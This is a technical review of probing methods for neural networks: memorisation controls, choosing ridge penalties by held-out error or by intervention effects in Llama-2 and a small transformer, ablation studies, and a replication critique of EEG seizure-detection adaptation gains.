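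They applied the method to 28 tasks, choosing a separate probe for each combination of task and network. The candidate probes had zero, one or two hidden layers and varying weight decay. On the tasks about words and pairs of words, a linear probe seldom had the highest evidence except on random vectors, for which the best probe predicted the most common class. Trained vectors always had higher evidence than random ones. FastText beat BERT on verb tense and on all the single-word tasks in Turkish, so the fixed word vectors that Pimentel and colleagues had used as a baseline were the better starting point for some properties.

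When each weight had its own penalty, the best linear probes for English part-of-speech tags had many weights close to zero. Using a linear probe therefore does not prevent overfitting when the vectors have hundreds of coordinates.

Like a code length, the evidence depends on assumptions made before the fit. Researchers use it to compare the priors and probe designs they have listed. For a neural probe, the integral is too large to compute exactly, so the software approximates it. The evidence ranks networks and probes as pairs, by how well each pair explains the labels for its complexity.

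### Removing the memorisable words

A simpler remedy for memorisation is to change the test set. Immer and colleagues split their single-word data by vocabulary, so no word appeared in both the training and test sets. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, CoNLL 2023) examined 17 standard probing datasets that lacked this split. By the paper's count, a probe could solve 97% of the test items for Penn Treebank tags just by recalling labels from the training set.

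They removed such items and scored the probes again. The accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer fell from about 97% to 84% on BERT, and from about 83% to 49% on a copy of BERT with random weights. The probes on the random network had relied far more on memorised labels, so ordinary accuracy separated the two networks clearly once those items were gone. The remaining items make up 3% of the test set and are an unusual sample with many rare words, so these scores are better for comparing networks than for judging how well a probe tags typical text.

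Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that description-length probes are not "inherently better" at this comparison. For a regular class of models with p weights and a large number n of examples, a standard approximation is that the model adds about (p/2) log n to the code length. This term depends on the size of the probe and the dataset, not on the activations. If it is the same for a trained and a random network, their code lengths can differ only because of the quality of the predictions, which an ordinary loss already measures.

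Voita and Titov's figures suggest that the approximation does not fit probes of this size. Their smallest probe has a single hidden layer of 50 units and about 53,000 weights. With 950,028 tokens, the formula gives roughly 530 kilobits for the model alone, but the online code for the real tags on ELMo's first layer took 90 kilobits for probe and tags together. The filtering experiment is the stronger part of the case, since it shows that a better test set can achieve much of what others had designed new measures to do. Ray Choudhury and Kalra claim only that description length may be unnecessary for some large datasets, and say they do not mean to criticise information-theoretic probing in general.

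### What later studies have kept

Newer studies have mostly kept the controls but not adopted the new selection criteria. Most of the 2026 studies compared earlier still choose their settings by how well the probe predicts held-out examples. Researchers still use random labels, including variants that match the control labels by position, to check a probe they have already chosen. To address the same concern that repeated words raised, they keep related examples, such as translations of one problem, on the same side of a split, so a probe cannot score well by recognising an item it has already seen.

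## Birth years in Llama-2 and the choice of ridge penalty

Researchers who probe for a quantity, such as a date, often fit ridge probes and choose the penalty whose probe best predicts held-out examples. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, where they probed the Llama-2 models for places and dates. Emneby and colleagues argue that prediction is the wrong criterion for finding a direction the network uses. They recommend judging each penalty by the effect of edits along the resulting direction.

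### How Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty

Gurnee and Tegmark ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through the models and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They fitted ridge probes to predict coordinates or dates, chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training set, and reported results on a separate test set.

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each example with a probe fitted to all the others. For ridge regression, a single fit gives the same errors if each training error is divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is how much the prediction for example i rises when its own target value rises by one. In an overfitted probe, hᵢ is close to 1, so the leave-one-out error is large even if the training error is tiny.

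In Llama-2-7B, the probes explained 78.5% of the variance in the death years of historical figures in the test set and 88.1% of the variance in world coordinates. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did about as well, at 77.5% and 89.7%. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the information is linearly decodable.

They also considered whether the network might encode only which country a place is in, with the probe learning where each country lies. To test this, they left whole countries or centuries out of the probe's training data. They then measured the share of other entities whose predictions were closer to an entity's true position than its own prediction was. Random guesses would give 0.5. For world places, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the country was left out, but for historical figures it barely changed when the century was left out (0.129 to 0.133). The probe's date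 predictions therefore did not depend on training on the right century.

These checks concern what a probe can decode. For evidence that the model uses what the probe decodes, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. Fixing one such neuron at different values changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for a famous song, film and book. They did not edit activations along the probe's direction, and they warn that a probe can predict well without the model using that direction.

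Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, made such edits for birth years. They found their directions with partial least squares, which looks for directions that covary strongly with the target. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions explained 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave for 1,000 well-known people. The method found nothing predictive with shuffled labels or random vectors. When they pushed activations along the leading direction, the model's answer for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, changed to 1929, 1932 and 1941. Across 100 held-out people, the size of the push and the year in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.84.

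### Why an unpenalised probe favours low-variance directions

Emneby and colleagues start from the ridge weight along a principal direction, which is the direction's covariance with the target divided by the sum of its variance and λ/n. They ask what weight a direction gets if it is unrelated to birth years.

Let zⱼ be person j's centred position on this direction and fⱼ the centred birth year, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_f. The covariance in the sample is the average of the n products zⱼfⱼ. If z and f are independent, each product has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_v σ_f. Averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n:

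typical chance covariance = σ_v σ_f / √n

An unpenalised probe divides this by the variance, σ_v²:

typical chance weight = σ_f / (σ_v √n)

As activations vary less along the direction, the chance covariance falls in proportion to σ_v. Without a penalty, the divisor falls in proportion to σ_v², so the weight grows without limit. A penalty keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n, so the weight eventually shrinks along with the covariance. The table gives typical chance weights for 8,000 people and a target with variance 1.

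| Standard deviation along the direction | Chance covariance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.00089 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.000089 |

Statisticians have long known that least squares is unstable along low-variance directions, and they usually worry about how this affects predictions on new data. Emneby and colleagues instead examine how it affects the direction of the weight vector. Their derivation shows why an unpenalised probe is likely to point away from whatever the network uses, but they acknowledge that it does not prove that a ridge probe points towards it.

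### Two networks with known correct answers

To test a direction by intervention, researchers need to know what the network should output after an edit. Emneby and colleagues chose two cases where they could work this out.

The first case uses Llama-2-7B and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, from Heinzerling and Inui's data. The prompt gives a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next token is the digit for the decade. Averaging the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, gives an expected decade between 0 and 9. The probe predicts the true birth year from the layer 8 activations at the last token of the name.

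They test a direction v by an interchange between two people, a base and a source:

Δa = (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Suppose the base was born in the 1920s and has position 1 along v, while the source was born in the 1980s and has position 4. The edit moves the base's activations by 3 along v and changes nothing else. If the network uses v for birth years, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. The intervention error is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the edit and the source's decade.

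The other network is a small transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model. Such a model switches at random between hidden states and emits symbols whose probabilities depend on the state. An observer who sees only the symbols can compute the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities, called the belief state, are all the observer needs to predict the next symbol as well as possible. The probe predicts the belief state from the network's 64 activations. Emneby and colleagues used every sequence of one to eight symbols, 9,840 in all, weighted by probability. To shift the belief, they made the smallest change in the activations that moved the probe's prediction by the desired amount. They then compared the network's output with the correct output for the new belief.

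They also needed a reference direction that did not come from a probe, so they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the intervention error. DAS learns one direction in Llama and a plane in the small transformer, because three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom.

### Good predictions from a direction with no effect

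The table compares the unpenalised probe, DAS, and the best of about a dozen ridge probes by intervention error. Prediction errors are MSEs on the data used for fitting. For DAS, the predictions come from a linear predictor fitted to the DAS direction or plane.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
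| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |

In both networks, the unpenalised probe predicts best and steers worst. In Llama, its intervention error is the same as with no edit. The ridge probe roughly halves that error, but even DAS gives only partial control. The typical miss, measured as the square root of the error, falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. In the small transformer, the ridge probe steers almost as well as DAS, although its prediction error is 42 times that of the unpenalised probe.

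The angles are more informative than DAS's low intervention error, because DAS was trained to minimise that error. Each ridge probe learned its weights from birth years or beliefs alone, and the interventions only helped to choose among a dozen trained probes. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so an angle of 26.3° is a substantial match.

Emneby and colleagues then found that, in the small transformer, 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight was on a single principal direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Variation this small could be rounding error, and it contributes almost nothing to the probe's predictions. According to the same figures, the rest of the weight is also on directions where the activations hardly vary, so ignoring this one would not fix the probe.

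In Llama the weight was spread over many directions, so a combination of them could have had an effect even if none did alone. They ran DAS within the 100 principal directions with the largest weights, which held 34.8% of the squared weight, and found no direction that changed the output. They also measured each principal direction's covariance with birth year on people not used to define the directions. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 lay within three standard errors of zero, as expected for most of them under the chance argument.

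Part of the difference in steering comes from the size of the edits. An interchange moves an activation only as far as two people differ along the direction. Going by the variances in the table, edits along the unpenalised direction in Llama are typically about 13 times smaller than edits along the ridge direction. Emneby and colleagues restrict the edits this way because larger ones could create activations that never occur naturally. Their result therefore shows that ordinary differences along the unpenalised direction do not affect the output, but it does not show what edits as large as the ridge ones would do. The restriction also pushes DAS towards high-variance directions, so the similar variances of DAS and ridge are weaker evidence than the similar angles.

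High variance alone does not make a direction effective. The leading principal direction in Llama has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the chosen ridge direction, and the ridge probe gives it little weight. A penalty can also be too strong. As λ rose past 10,000 in Llama, the ridge direction again became less aligned with the DAS direction, and the intervention error increased.

Chance covariance may explain this too. Under a very strong penalty, each direction's weight becomes proportional to its sample covariance with the target, so a direction unrelated to the target still gets some weight unless that covariance is exactly zero. Chance covariance is largest where activations vary most. It is typically about 1.8 for the leading principal direction, while the covariance for a direction with variance 3.83 could be at most 1.96, even if that direction predicted birth years perfectly.

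### What held-out error detects

Gurnee and Tegmark's method would not have selected the unpenalised probe in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the people, its MSE was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the other 20%. The ridge probe's MSE was nearly the same on both groups, at 0.27 and 0.28.

A textbook approximation accounts for the unpenalised figures. Suppose the best linear probe, fitted with unlimited data, would have an error of s². Least squares with d weights and n examples then has a training error of about s²(1 − d/n) and a test error of about s²/(1 − d/n). Here d is 4,096 and n is 6,400, so 1 − d/n is 0.36. A training error of 0.05 implies an s² of about 0.14 and a test error of about 0.39. With all 8,000 people, the same s² gives a training error of 0.068, against the reported 0.067. The probe's very low error in the table is therefore largely what we would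 expect from fitting 4,096 weights to 8,000 people.

In the small transformer, selecting the probe with the lower held-out error would pick the wrong one. The unpenalised probe had an error of 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but the unpenalised probe had almost no effect on the output.

In Llama, the probe relies on small covariances that arose by chance in the training sample, so held-out error rises. In the small transformer, the belief state is an exact function of the sequence, and low-variance directions carry some information about it that also holds for unseen sequences. This information improves the probe's predictions, but the network's output does not depend on it, and Emneby and colleagues do not explain where it comes from. More data would not help, since the unpenalised probe fails even when it is fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

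### How strong is the case for choosing λ by intervention?

The small transformer shows that the two criteria can disagree, but how much they disagree in Llama is unclear because Emneby and colleagues do not report which λ would have had the lowest held-out MSE. They plot prediction error against λ only for the training data, where a stronger penalty can never lower the error. The ridge probe's errors on training and held-out people are nearly equal, which suggests that a weaker penalty might have predicted better. If the probe with the lowest held-out MSE had an intervention error close to 7.07, choosing λ by held-out MSE would have been good enough. The comparison with the unpenalised probe cannot settle this, since held-out selection already rejects that probe.

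They also chose λ by intervention error and reported the error on the same data. They chose the layer with a similar sweep, and trained and scored DAS without a split. Selection among a dozen probes is unlikely to explain a fall from 13.7 to 7.07, but it makes small differences, such as the one between ridge and DAS, hard to interpret. It would be cleaner to choose λ using interchanges among one group of people and report the error for another group.

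Emneby and colleagues test one language model and one property, and they score only the decade digit. This score would miss any effect of an edit on other properties. In Llama-2-7B, Heinzerling and Inui found that their edits had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the targeted property and 0.53 with properties that were not targeted. They suggest that the model may share some directions for small and large numbers in general. An edit along such a direction could raise the predicted decade and also change answers about population or elevation.

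A successful interchange can also mislead about how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied edits with the same formula as the birth-year interchange. They combined two directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The activations for the two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, which has no effect on later parts of the network. They do not differ along the dormant direction, although a change there can affect the output. An interchange along v applies part of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one. The output then changes as if the edit had changed the network's own variable, even though the network normally uses neither direction for that variable.

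Emneby and colleagues copy positions that the source's activations really have, and say that this limits the risk. It does not rule the risk out, because Makelov and colleagues found the problem while also copying real positions. DAS is particularly exposed because it trains on the outcome of the edits, and a direction of this kind can score well. The problem is less likely here for two reasons. Makelov and colleagues found it in the hidden layers inside a network's blocks, and they argue that the main stream of activations between blocks, which the birth-year study edits, is less prone to it. The ridge direction is also close to the DAS direction, even though the ridge weights were learned from prediction alone.

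Selection by intervention is also limited in practice because it requires a known correct output for each edit, which is easy to define for a decade but much harder for a property such as honesty.

### Penalties for classification probes

Emneby and colleagues' theory covers probes that predict quantities, whereas most probing studies use classifiers. Emneby and colleagues name the logistic probes of Gao and colleagues as a natural next case. Gao and colleagues try 100 penalties per probe, equivalent to C from 0.0001 to 100, and choose the one with the highest validation accuracy, breaking ties in favour of the stronger penalty. Because they want directions for steering, they also test whether a direction is stable by refitting the probe 20 times, each time without a random 20% of the examples. The median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuned penalties and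 0.81 with a fixed one.

Stability is useful, but it does not show that the network uses the direction. The unpenalised probe in the small transformer comes from a complete enumeration, so it has no sampling variation, yet it has no effect.

Gao and colleagues' main steering measure also does not test whether the model uses what the probe finds. They calculate how far to push the activations for the probe's own probability to reach 0.9999, then count the push as a success if the probability reaches that value. For a linear probe, algebra guarantees success, and the success rate was 100% in every setting. In one of their examples, a push towards hate speech produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." In a separate test, a language model judged steered movie texts without being told which method produced them. Their probe controlled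 sentiment more strongly than a rival method, but the test did not compare penalties.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made the comparison between λ values that Gao and colleagues did not. For two classes with mean activations μ₁ and μ₀, they calculate

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

and scale it to length 1. Σ is the covariance within the classes and I the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for variation within the classes, and a very large λ gives the difference between the class means. They measured how well each direction separates the classes and how strongly it steers, in three language models. To keep large pushes from winning automatically, they adjusted each push so that all had the same average effect on predictions for unrelated text.

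For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best λ for classification differed from the best λ for steering in all three models. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the means. A sweep over layers showed the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This supports Emneby and colleagues' view that prediction and intervention need different penalties, and extends the evidence to classification, although the directions come from a formula and not from trained logistic probes.

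Sadeghi and Becker also select λ more carefully. To test whether an intermediate value steers better than the plain difference between the means, they choose it on one held-out split and measure its effect on another. For sentiment, the intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference between the means. But this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering, and it varied with the layer and the editing method. A λ chosen by intervention may therefore suit only the kind of intervention used to choose it.

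Other studies avoid choosing a penalty by using class means. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this, and compared the five versions of each tuned probe from their cross-validation. The least similar pair had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for the other, compared with 0.99 for the class-mean difference. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar family of directions between a probe and the difference of means. Its results on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird correlates with the background, improved steadily as the direction moved towards the difference of means.

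A score that hardly changes with the penalty is not evidence that the probe's direction can be used to correct a model's outputs. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that varying C from 0.001 to 10 changed a hallucination probe's AUC by at most 0.8%, and interprets this as a sign of a robust direction. Pushing activations along that direction at one layer and one position did not correct the model's outputs, though other edits might. The birth-year probes show that directions can predict similarly and still have different effects. Only comparing the weight vectors would show whether the direction itself stayed the same as C changed.

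### What ablating one direction can show

Many studies use ablation to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. They remove the activations' component along the probe's direction and measure how much the network's performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this often leaves the information in place. Suppose a network stores the same value y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first. After ablation the activations are (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the network uses the first coordinate, its performance falls, and if it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

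Jiang trained small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (which update a running summary of the input) on tasks with exactly known answers. One task was parity, where the network tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After ablating one direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

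To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang fitted a probe, deleted its direction, fitted another to what remained, and continued until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. As a baseline, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. On parity and a task about combining permutations, ablating one direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%, but the networks depended on the directions as a group. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 4%.

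The random-deletion baseline matters because deleting many directions can damage a network regardless of what they encode. On a task about nested brackets, the transformer lost 93% of its above-chance accuracy when the procedure deleted 100 of its 128 dimensions, but random deletions of the same size removed 59%. The contrast was much clearer with 32 directions, where the procedure removed 83% and random deletions removed 4%.

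Jiang's result limits what the birth-year experiment can show. The unpenalised direction in Llama has no effect, but birth-year information at that layer can still affect the output, since edits along the ridge direction change the network's answers. The ridge result does not show that the network depends on that direction alone, because an interchange tests only whether changing the activations along a direction changes the output. Jiang's deletions test whether the network can perform the task without a set of directions.

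Standardisation can make an ablation even harder to interpret, because converting the probe back to raw activations enlarges its weights on coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained state-space model on parity, activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Ablating that direction removed 0.02% of the model's performance, whereas deleting the larger set of directions removed most of it. Jiang therefore compares how much activations vary along each probe direction and along random directions before interpreting an ablation.

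Even the larger deletions remove only information that a linear probe can detect. In the pretrained models they usually left some of it behind, since the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. In one small state-space model, deleting 23 directions reduced new probes to chance on parity without hurting the network's performance. The network could therefore solve the task without any linearly decodable record of the answer at that layer.

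## Seizure detection and the effect of scaling and tuning the probe

Researchers also use probes to compare two versions of a network, such as before and after further training. They fit a probe to each version's activations and attribute the difference in score to the network. This only works if the probe's training suits both versions equally well. In a 2026 case about seizure detection, it suited one version better than the other.

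An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, Dani and Liebe (2026) used two networks, BIOT and CBraMod, that others had pretrained on unlabelled EEG recordings. BIOT had learned by matching altered copies of the same recording, and CBraMod by filling in masked stretches. Dani and Liebe continued this training on unlabelled recordings from the dataset they wanted to classify, but updated only the last block of each network, about 9% of its parameters. They then fitted a probe to detect seizures.

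On CHB-MIT, a public seizure dataset, they reported that AUC, multiplied by 100 so that chance is 50, rose from 46.9 to 83.1 for BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod, gains of 36.2 and 29.5 points. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) ran the released code and wrote their own version to check it. They traced gains of this size to two faults in the code. Several smaller gains depended on how they trained the probe.

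### Two faults in the released code

The adaptation step loads the pretrained weights only if the user sets a configuration key, and none of the released files sets it. By default, the baseline probe uses the pretrained encoder, while the "adapted" probe uses a randomly initialised encoder whose last block has had a little training. With these defaults, the code gave BIOT a gain of 34.2 points, close to the published figure. A probe on a random encoder with no adaptation scored about as well as the "adapted" one.

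A probe scored 90.1 on BIOT with random weights and 55.0 on pretrained BIOT, a surprising result from a test set of only two patients. When Johny and Sankoorikal rotated which patients they tested on, the average advantage of random weights over pretrained ones fell from 35.8 points to 0.2, with large differences in both directions.

The other fault is in the released probe for CBraMod. It uses the output of the model's last layer, which turns the encoder's vectors back into brain signals, instead of the encoder's output. It also leaves dropout on, which adds noise to the activations. The table shows AUC on the original test patients when adaptation starts from the pretrained weights. "Frozen" means pretrained but not adapted.

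| Activations | Dropout | Frozen | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction layer | On | 65.4 | 74.0 | 8.7 |
| Reconstruction layer | Off | 83.3 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| Encoder | On | 87.1 | 87.5 | 0.4 |
| Encoder | Off | 92.0 | 92.0 | 0.01 |

With dropout off and the probe on the encoder, frozen CBraMod scores well above the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe reported after adaptation. With the same kind of probe, starting from pretrained weights changed BIOT's score by −0.6 points (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6).

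These results show what the released code does, but Johny and Sankoorikal could not confirm which settings produced the published figures. None of the configurations they tried reproduced the published CHB-MIT results as a whole, and Dani and Liebe had not answered their questions by 16 November 2026.

### Gains that depended on the probe's training

Johny and Sankoorikal then designed a stricter test. The original labels, which at least 14 papers use, counted a ten-second window as positive only if a seizure started or ended inside it, so a window entirely within a seizure was labelled negative. Of the 252 positive test windows, 206 were extra overlapping copies. The new test counts any window that overlaps a seizure as positive and removes the copies from the validation and test data. It also rotates through five groups of test patients on both CHB-MIT and Siena, a smaller dataset with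 14 patients and 47 seizures.

In this test, CBraMod gained at most 0.3 points from adaptation, but BIOT still gained 1.9 points on CHB-MIT, 9.2 on Siena and 4.1 on a filtered version of Siena. Every probe up to this point had used a fixed learning rate of 0.0004 and ten epochs (passes through the training data). The software kept the probe from the epoch with the best validation AUC. In one check on BIOT, the best epoch was the tenth and last in 58 of 90 fits, which suggests that many probes were still improving when training stopped.

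They therefore ran the same, more thorough hyperparameter search on the frozen and adapted networks. The first version covered 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 200 epochs each. The second covered 30 combinations with up to 500 epochs each, and stopped a fit once validation AUC had not improved for 20 epochs. In both versions, they kept the combination and epoch with the highest validation AUC. The table shows BIOT's gain from adaptation in AUC points. The activations in each row are identical, so only the probe's training differs.

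| Test | Fixed recipe | 16 settings | 30 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, five patient groups | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Siena, five patient groups | +9.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Filtered Siena, five patient groups | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Original CHB-MIT test patients, BIOT's native input scaling | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The gain from adaptation on Siena shrank because the baseline improved more than the adapted network. With the 30-setting search, frozen BIOT rose from 51.3 to 73.6, while the adapted version rose from about 61 to about 75. Training the probe properly raised the frozen network's score by 22 points, more than twice the apparent gain from adaptation under the fixed recipe.

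The last row of the table shows why absolute scores matter. With the fixed recipe, frozen BIOT scored 33.1 and adapted BIOT 41.9, a gain of 8.8 points, but both probes were worse than chance. Adapting on EEG also seemed to beat adapting on random noise by 8.6 points. With the larger search, every version scored above 72, and adapting on EEG scored 0.6 points lower than adapting on noise.

Stronger adaptation produced a larger apparent gain. Raising the adaptation learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.001 gave BIOT 21.1 points on Siena with the fixed recipe, but only 2.4 with the 30-setting search. Some of that drop may be due to the number of random seeds per patient group, which was one for the first figure and three for the second. The interval around the 2.4-point gain runs from −5.3 to +10.0, so a useful benefit remains possible.

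### Why the size of the activations matters

The same change in a probe's weight has more effect when the activations are larger. The optimiser used here, AdamW, divides out the size of the gradient, so it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If a weight has moved from zero to 0.1, it adds 0.1 to the probe's score when the activation is 1 and 0.7 when the activation is 7. A probe on the smaller activations therefore needs about seven times as many steps to change its score by the same amount. With plain gradient descent the factor would be about 49, because the gradient also grows with the activations.

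Activations from untrained BIOT were 3.5 to 11 times larger than those from pretrained BIOT, depending on the dataset. On Siena, the standard deviation was about 8.5 for the untrained network and 1.2 for the pretrained one. Ten epochs may have been too few for the probe on the pretrained network to use what the activations contain, so its score partly measures how fast a classifier learns from activations of that size.

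Three probes on the original test patients show how much this can matter:

| Probe | Pretrained BIOT | Untrained BIOT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe, raw activations | 55.0 | 90.1 |
| Fixed recipe, standardised activations | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Logistic regression, standardised activations | 84.0 | 89.1 |

Standardising the activations reduced the gap between the networks from 35 points to 5, although neither network changed. Standardising does not change which linear probes are possible, but it rescaled the activations so that ten epochs of training improved the probe more.

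These sizes are directly relevant to the comparison between pretrained and untrained networks. Two other results suggest that ease of training also explains much of the gains from adaptation. Standardising the activations, with the recipe otherwise unchanged, cut BIOT's gain on Siena from 9.2 to 1.7 points. Johny and Sankoorikal also adapted BIOT on random noise with the same mean and standard deviation per channel as the EEG. This produced 7.6 of the 9.2 points, so most of the gain did not require EEG data. The remaining 1.6 points could be chance.

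### Raw and standardised activations in practice

The choice between raw and standardised activations also affects the evidence for another of Dani and Liebe's claims, that performance under a fixed compute budget peaks with only 20–50% of the unlabelled data. Johny and Sankoorikal tested this on Siena by adapting BIOT on between 896 and 4,174 windows, always with 132 optimiser steps. With raw activations and the fixed recipe, the adapted network scored about 12.7 points above the frozen one at every amount of data. This fits a weaker form of the claim, that performance stops improving after a small share of the data. With standardised activations, the advantage was only about 2.9 points, too small under their rules to support the claim.

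Adapting BIOT on noise produced similarly shaped curves, so the flat curve may mean only that a little training of any kind makes BIOT's activations easier for this probe to use. The analysis was not repeated with the larger search, so even the 2.9 points come from the fixed recipe.

Standardising did not always help. On the original test patients, it lowered frozen CBraMod's score from 92.0 to 88.5 with the fixed recipe. Standardising enlarges coordinates that barely vary, as the algebra of ridge probes showed earlier, and this may hurt performance when those coordinates hold mostly noise. Johny and Sankoorikal recommend running the same search on both raw and standardised activations for every network in a comparison.

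### How far the search can be trusted

In the 30-setting search, 864 of the 1,010 selected fits used a learning rate or weight decay at the edge of the grid. When the largest or smallest value tried gives the best validation AUC, a better value may lie outside the grid, perhaps further outside for one network than for the other.

The count of 864 selections on the edge of the grid overstates the problem. The grid had six learning rates and five weight decays, so 18 of its 30 combinations lie on an edge, and a random choice would land on one 60% of the time. The smallest weight decay was also zero, so the grid could not extend below it. The 428 fits that chose the largest learning rate, 0.01, are more worrying because a larger one might have done better. Widening the search from 16 to 30 settings had already changed some results by several points. Across 18 comparisons, covering both networks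 and both raw and standardised activations, the largest gain rose from 0.9 to 5.7 points.

Johny and Sankoorikal therefore added a check that does not depend on a learning rate or a number of epochs. The objective of penalised logistic regression has a single minimum, and a standard solver can run until it reaches it. They fitted these probes to two sets of BIOT activations, trying seven values of C from 0.0001 to 100 and choosing by validation AUC. All 840 fits converged, which removes doubts about unfinished training. However, the chosen C was the smallest or largest value tried in 45 of 120 cases, so the range of penalties may have been too narrow.

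None of the eight comparisons in this check showed a benefit from adapting on EEG. On the original test patients with BIOT's native scaling, all four comparisons ruled out differences larger than 3 points. The 30-setting search had given 5.7 points for one of these comparisons, so that figure is probably due in part to the search. On Siena, three of the four comparisons remained unresolved, and one interval included a benefit of 10.8 points.

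Even a tuned probe on frozen BIOT detects seizures poorly on Siena. It scored 73.6, while logistic regression on 112 hand-designed features, such as the power in each frequency band, scored 83.4.

### Comparisons that remain unresolved

Failing to find a gain does not show that there is none, so Johny and Sankoorikal also tested for equivalence. They call two networks equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between −3 and +3 points. With the 30-setting search, 12 of the 18 comparisons met this standard. These are the other six:

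| Network and test | Activations | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, original test patients | Standardised | −0.5 | −8.9 to +7.9 |
| BIOT, original test patients, native input scaling | Standardised | +5.7 | −1.0 to +12.3 |
| BIOT, Siena | Raw | +1.7 | −1.0 to +4.4 |
| BIOT, Siena | Standardised | +1.7 | −0.7 to +4.1 |
| BIOT, filtered Siena | Standardised | +1.3 | −6.0 to +8.7 |
| CBraMod, CHB-MIT | Raw | +0.3 | −11.1 to +11.8 |

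The intervals for the original test patients reflect only differences between random seeds, because the patients stay the same. The other four come from five patient groups and include a correction for overlap. Each group's probe trains on many of the same patients as the others, so the five results are not independent. If s² is the variance between the five results, the usual formula gives their average a variance of s²/5, while the correction by Nadeau and Bengio uses

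s² (1/5 + test size / training size)

On Siena the ratio of test to training size is 0.347, so the correction makes the intervals about 1.65 times as wide. For the original gain of 9.2 points, the ordinary interval runs from 2.3 to 16.2 and the corrected one from −2.3 to 20.7. The corrected interval includes zero, so data from five patient groups could not firmly establish that gain, regardless of how the probe was scaled and tuned.

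The 3-point limit is an analytic choice with no clinical basis. With a 1-point limit, only 2 of the 18 comparisons would count as equivalent. The search also leaves out some versions of the experiment. BIOT gained 11.9 points on Siena with the released code's default probe instead of the plain linear one, and 9.8 points on CHB-MIT when the whole encoder was adapted instead of only its last block. Both figures come from the fixed recipe, so they could shrink as the others did.

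### Whose mean and standard deviation?

Johny and Sankoorikal computed the mean and standard deviation for standardising from the training patients only. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) show in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that preprocessing a whole dataset before splitting it can make a cross-validation score too high or too low, even if the preprocessing ignores the labels. They found this for three kinds of preprocessing, including rescaling the features. Some researchers standardise before splitting because they assume that a step that ignores the labels cannot leak information about them. Moscovich and Rosset are particularly concerned about data with few examples and many features, which describes many probing datasets.

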